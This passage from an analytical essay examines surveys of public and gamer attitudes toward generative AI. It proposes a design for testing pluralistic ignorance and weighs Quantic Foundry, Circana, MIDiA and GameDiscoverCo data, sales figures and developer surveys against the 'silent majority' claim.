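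French researchers will survey 150 to 200 students to test whether those who think their peers use AI opportunistically are more willing to do so themselves (*Generative AI and Opportunistic Use*, 2026). The students will answer once and receive no correction of their beliefs about their peers, so the study, like Stone's, will have difficulty separating cause from effect.

### A survey that would test the claim

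No published survey appears to have asked both supporters and critics of AI whether most people share their view, so the claim that both sides feel outnumbered remains untested.

Research on climate policy shows how to test for a silent majority. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* used a representative sample of 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but on average people estimated that support at 37% to 43%, mistaking a majority for a minority. Guessing towards the middle can't explain this error, because it would have left the estimates above 50%.

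A survey on AI could start with a question pollsters already ask, such as whether AI does more harm than good. Respondents would give their own answer and estimate how many out of every 100 American adults would choose each option. Naming the group would keep people from guessing about their friends or their social media feeds, and using the same options for both questions would let researchers compare the guesses with people's actual answers. Half the sample should guess first, in case stating an opinion makes people think it is more popular.

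An AI survey should ask people for an exact number when they estimate how many others share their views. In Verasight's *Americans guess about half the country shares their core beliefs*, a poll about what it means for a statement to be true, people chose from ranges instead. The most common range was 41% to 60%, which includes both people who feel outnumbered and people who think they are in the majority. Another 28% gave no estimate because they were unsure or didn't understand the question. An AI survey should also let people give no estimate, since someone with no idea what others think doesn't feel outnumbered.

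Suppose that 40% of adults say AI does more good and 60% say it does more harm. The two camps' average guesses would distinguish several possibilities:

| Supporters' guess of support | Critics' guess of support | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | Both camps think they have the majority, and only critics are right |
| 35% | 60% | Both camps feel outnumbered, and only supporters are right |
| 65% | 60% | Both camps think supporters have the majority, and critics are an overlooked majority |
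| 42% | 38% | Both camps judge public opinion about right |

Averages can hide large minorities, so the researchers should also report what share of people on each side feel outnumbered. They could offer a random half of the sample a middle answer, such as "equal amounts", to see how many people say they feel outnumbered only because they have no middle answer to choose.

The sample must be large, because strong supporters of AI are rare. Asked a question like Pew's, only about 90 people in a random sample of 1,000 adults would say they are mainly excited. If their guesses varied as much as those in Zhu and Molnar's study, their average would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points. A sample of 4,000 adults would reduce that to a little over 2. A small bonus for accurate guesses would discourage people from giving answers that favor their own side.

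To find out whether an overlooked majority is also silent, the survey would have to ask whether people had told anyone their view in the past month, and whom. A list experiment with part of the sample could check whether some people hide their opinion even from the pollster. The researchers could tell a random half of the participants the true figures and contact everyone again a few weeks later. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) combined a test for pluralistic ignorance with messages about the real consensus in several countries in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. With AI, the follow-up should ask whether people had changed their minds as well as whether they had spoken up, because a majority that grows after the announcement may have gained new supporters rather than made existing ones more willing to speak.

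## Three surveys of video game players

Supporters and opponents of generative AI in video games can each cite a survey in which the other side is a small minority, and each side describes the other as noisy. In *The gamers hate generative AI*, Michet writes that AI's "boosters" are very common on Reddit and Bluesky but that players loathe the technology. Michet cites a survey by the market research firm Quantic Foundry in which more than 85% of respondents were negative about generative AI in games, including 62.7% who were very negative, and fewer than 8% were positive.

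Mat Piscatella, an analyst at the research firm Circana, takes the opposite view and called the opponents of AI "a vocal minority", according to Outlook Respawn's *Do Gamers Care About GenAI?*. The article, whose headline includes the phrase "a Silent Majority", reports that Circana found most US players were neutral or unsure. The research firm MIDiA reached a similar conclusion. Elliott writes in *What gamers really think about gen AI in games* that players staunchly against generative AI are "likely the vocal minority".

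A fourth survey helps explain why these three disagree. In *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, Carless reports on a survey by the analysis firm GameDiscoverCo of about 3,800 keen users of Steam, the main online shop for PC games.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Subject | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantic Foundry | October–December 2025 | 1,799 players who had just taken its online quiz | Attitude to generative AI in games | 85% | about 7% | under 8% |
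| MIDiA | July–September 2024 | 6,300 players in nine countries | Developers' use of generative AI, and its effect on buying | 19% | 60% | 20% |
| Circana | December 2025 | US players | Buying a game with AI-made art, dialogue, text, music or voices | just over 25% | over 50% | under 10% |
| GameDiscoverCo | June–July 2026 | about 3,800 keen Steam users | Buying a game that discloses AI use | 31% | 26% | 43% |

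In March 2024, 22% of Circana's respondents had a negative view of generative AI in video games. Neither Outlook Respawn nor theGeek's *Most Players Do Not Care Much About Generative AI in Video Games* gives Circana's sample size. If Circana asked 1,000 people each time, the rise could be due to chance.

### Who answered

Quantic Foundry (2025) recruited its respondents through the Gamer Motivation Profile, a five-minute quiz that tells people what they enjoy most in games. After seeing their results, they could choose to answer further questions. Roughly two million people have taken the quiz, and some websites later mistakenly reported that figure as the number surveyed.

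People who take such a quiz are unusually interested in games. GamesMarket reports that 95% of the sample were "core" or "hardcore" players, and that 90% played on a PC and 30% on a phone or tablet. Most American players are more casual. In Circana's *71% of US Consumers Play Video Games* (2024), 92% of players played on a phone or tablet.

The samples also differ in age. Only 2% of Quantic Foundry's respondents were 45 or older, compared with 37% of American players in a Circana survey covered by GamesIndustry.biz's *Circana*. Among Quantic Foundry's respondents, 22% of this older group were positive about AI in games, compared with 3% of those aged 13 to 17. If people aged 45 and over had made up 37% of the sample and answered the same way, the positive share would have been about 13%, which is still low. That estimate is based on about 36 older people who liked games enough to take the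 quiz. MIDiA found that players over 55 were more likely to be negative than positive.

Enthusiasm for games doesn't explain the 85% by itself. GameDiscoverCo's respondents were also committed PC players, and only 31% of them were negative. But the firm recruits people through giveaways, and someone hoping to win a free game may care less about how the studio made it than someone who wants to analyse their own taste.

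### What the firms asked

Quantic Foundry asked how people felt about AI in games, while Circana and GameDiscoverCo asked about buying games that use it. A player can hate an AI-made poster in a game and still buy the game for its sword fights.

The question asked probably matters more than who answered. When asked about buying, keen Steam users were only about 6 points more negative than US players in general. But keen players asked about their feelings were 54 points more negative than keen players asked about buying. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of keen players came from different places and answered at least six months apart.

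The positive answers are also hard to compare. GameDiscoverCo's 43% combines 19.6% who were completely satisfied with AI in games and 23.4% who saw no problem with it, according to WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games*. Circana's figure of under 10% counts people who would be more interested in a game because of AI. Someone who simply sees no problem with AI would probably have told Circana they were neutral.

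MIDiA's neutral answer included a condition. Elliott reports in *New research* that 60% of players were neutral "as long as the game is good". That phrase gives people a reason to be neutral, and even someone who expects AI to make games worse could agree with it. One man told MIDiA's interviewers that he was happy for AI to add trees to a landscape but would not play a game if creative workers might have lost their jobs to AI. Elliott says that even players who would tick "neutral" can hold such views. Still, the condition probably didn't create the neutral majority, because Circana also found one, and theGeek's account of Circana's question includes no such condition.

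Many players accept some uses of AI and reject others, so their answer to a broad question may depend on which use comes to mind. About half of the 2,100 usable comments GameDiscoverCo collected expressed such mixed views, and programming was the use people most often called acceptable. Even among Quantic Foundry's respondents, who were most hostile to AI-made art, music and writing, half were positive or neutral about AI that adjusts a game's difficulty to the player.

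Some of the gap between MIDiA and Quantic Foundry may be because the surveys were a year apart. When Quantic Foundry asked players in 2024 about AI-generated quests and dialogue, 46% were negative. In late 2025, 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue. Circana's negative share rose by only about 3 points over a similar period, so keen players may have turned against AI while most others did not. But in 2024 quests and dialogue were a single item in a list of game features, whereas the later questions were all about AI, which may have made respondents think harder about their objections.

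### What sales show

People who think players don't mind AI often point to sales. Jacob Navok, a former business director at the publisher Square Enix, cited the number of people playing the shooter *Arc Raiders*, according to Notebookcheck's *Ex-Square Enix executive says gamers don't care about generative AI*. The game's developer, Embark Studios, had used AI to voice some lines. Piscatella added *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* and *Crimson Desert*. Both contained AI-made images that their developers said they had left in by accident. *Crimson Desert* sold more than 3 million copies.

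Suppose a shop sells 100 copies of a game with AI voices. Forty buyers don't know about the AI voices, 35 know and don't mind, and 25 dislike them but want to play with their friends. The shop records 100 sales, as it would if all the buyers loved AI. It has no record of the 20 customers who didn't buy the game because of the voices.

Many buyers probably don't know when a game uses AI. Among GameDiscoverCo's keen users, 45% only glance at the AI notice on a game's Steam page and 11% don't look at it. The notice can also be missing or incomplete, and only 17% believed that developers fully disclose their use of AI in images and sound. *Clair Obscur* came out in April 2025, but the argument about its images peaked that December, when the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes. Most people who bought the game in its first months had probably heard nothing about the images.

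Other players dislike AI but still buy games that use it. In GameDiscoverCo's survey, 8% said they would never buy a game that disclosed AI use, and another 23% disliked AI but did not rule out buying. So about three-quarters of these critics might still be counted in the sales figures. The hit games do show that a game can sell well despite using AI and being criticised for it.

They are much weaker evidence about a typical game. fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam* examined all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026 and estimated that the top 1% earned about 94% of the revenue. Revenue totals are no better as evidence. Tech4Gamers' *Games With Generative AI Labels Have Made Over $660 Million on Steam* reports a large sum, but fragwyz found that the two best-selling AI games in a quarter often earned about half or more of that quarter's revenue from AI games.

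Comparisons of ordinary games support the critics' view. Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, analysed 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, using the number of reviews in each game's first month as a stand-in for sales because only developers know the real figures. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that games with an AI notice received about 53% fewer reviews than others, after accounting for publisher, developer experience and type of game. The gap was larger for accomplished developers. fragwyz found that AI games were about 55% as likely as others to reach 100 reviews.

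"Stigma" may be the wrong explanation, though. A developer with little money may use AI for the art and have nothing left for advertising. AI may also make the art worse, and shoppers could then turn away without knowing or caring how the art was made. Burton calculated that a hidden factor would have to make AI use 2.7 times as likely and cut reviews by 22% to explain the gap. A small budget could plausibly do both. A better test would show shoppers the same game's page, with the AI notice visible to a random half of them, and compare how many in each group buy the game.

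### Frequent buyers and developers

Critics can also reply that most players have little influence on which games succeed, and Piscatella's own data support this. VGC's *More than 60% of US game players only buy two games* covers a 2025 Circana survey in which a third of players bought no games and 14% bought at least one a month. "Hyper enthusiast, price-insensitive players are really keeping things going," Piscatella said. In a group of 100 players with the surveyed buying habits, the 14 frequent buyers would buy at least 168 games a year, while the 30 or so who buy one or two a year would buy at most about 60 in total.

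This also makes Circana's neutral majority less meaningful. A woman who plays only free puzzle games on her phone doesn't buy games, so she can truthfully say that AI would not affect which ones she buys.

But the reply works only if frequent buyers are more hostile to AI than other players, and the evidence on that is mixed. The keen players in Quantic Foundry's survey were overwhelmingly hostile, but those in GameDiscoverCo's were not, and MIDiA found that people who play every day were mostly neutral. None of these figures is specifically for people who buy a game every month.

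Surveys of developers support the critics more strongly. The Game Developers Conference, an annual industry event, surveys people who work in games. In the results published in November 2026, more than half of respondents said generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry (Lane, 2026, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*). In the previous survey, which more than 2,300 people answered in late 2025, 52% called the impact negative and 7% positive.

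Craig's *Over 50% of game developers say generative AI is harming the industry* reports that the negative share was 30% a year earlier, and TechSpot reports that it was 18% the year before that. The size of the last jump is uncertain. GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs* reports that GDC had redesigned the survey so thoroughly that it avoided comparisons with earlier years.

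The respondents also included marketers, executives and investors, who may see AI differently from artists and programmers. In the late 2025 survey, 30% of people at game studios used generative AI, compared with 58% at publishers, support teams and marketing firms. Some used it unwillingly, including a developer in Ukraine, quoted by Wccftech, who wrote, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

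Developers know more than players about how AI affects developers' work, and they could lose their jobs to it. They can influence games directly because they make them, but their opinion isn't evidence of what players think. Elliott suggests that much of the hostility online comes from developers, journalists and influencers rather than customers, but gives no count of posts to support this.

Studios sometimes give way to critics, even when a game is selling well. Embark brought actors back to record more lines for *Arc Raiders*, which now has fewer AI voices than at launch.

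### A majority that doesn't mind much

Piscatella's claim fits the data on players as a whole better than Michet's does. Circana and MIDiA both found that most players were neutral or unsure about AI, at least when deciding what to buy. Michet's claim fits keen PC players, especially on AI-made art and writing, but the 1,799 people who took the quiz can't represent all players.

The neutral majority doesn't support AI either. In Circana's survey, AI would put off more than twice as many players as it would attract. MIDiA found an even split, but its survey is older and covered a different set of countries. It is also unclear how many players dislike AI but would buy the games anyway, because no firm asked a broad sample about feelings alone.

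None of the firms asked players whether they had ever commented publicly on AI in games, so the "silent" part of the claim is untested. People rarely post about things they don't mind, so these players could plausibly be silent without hiding their opinion.
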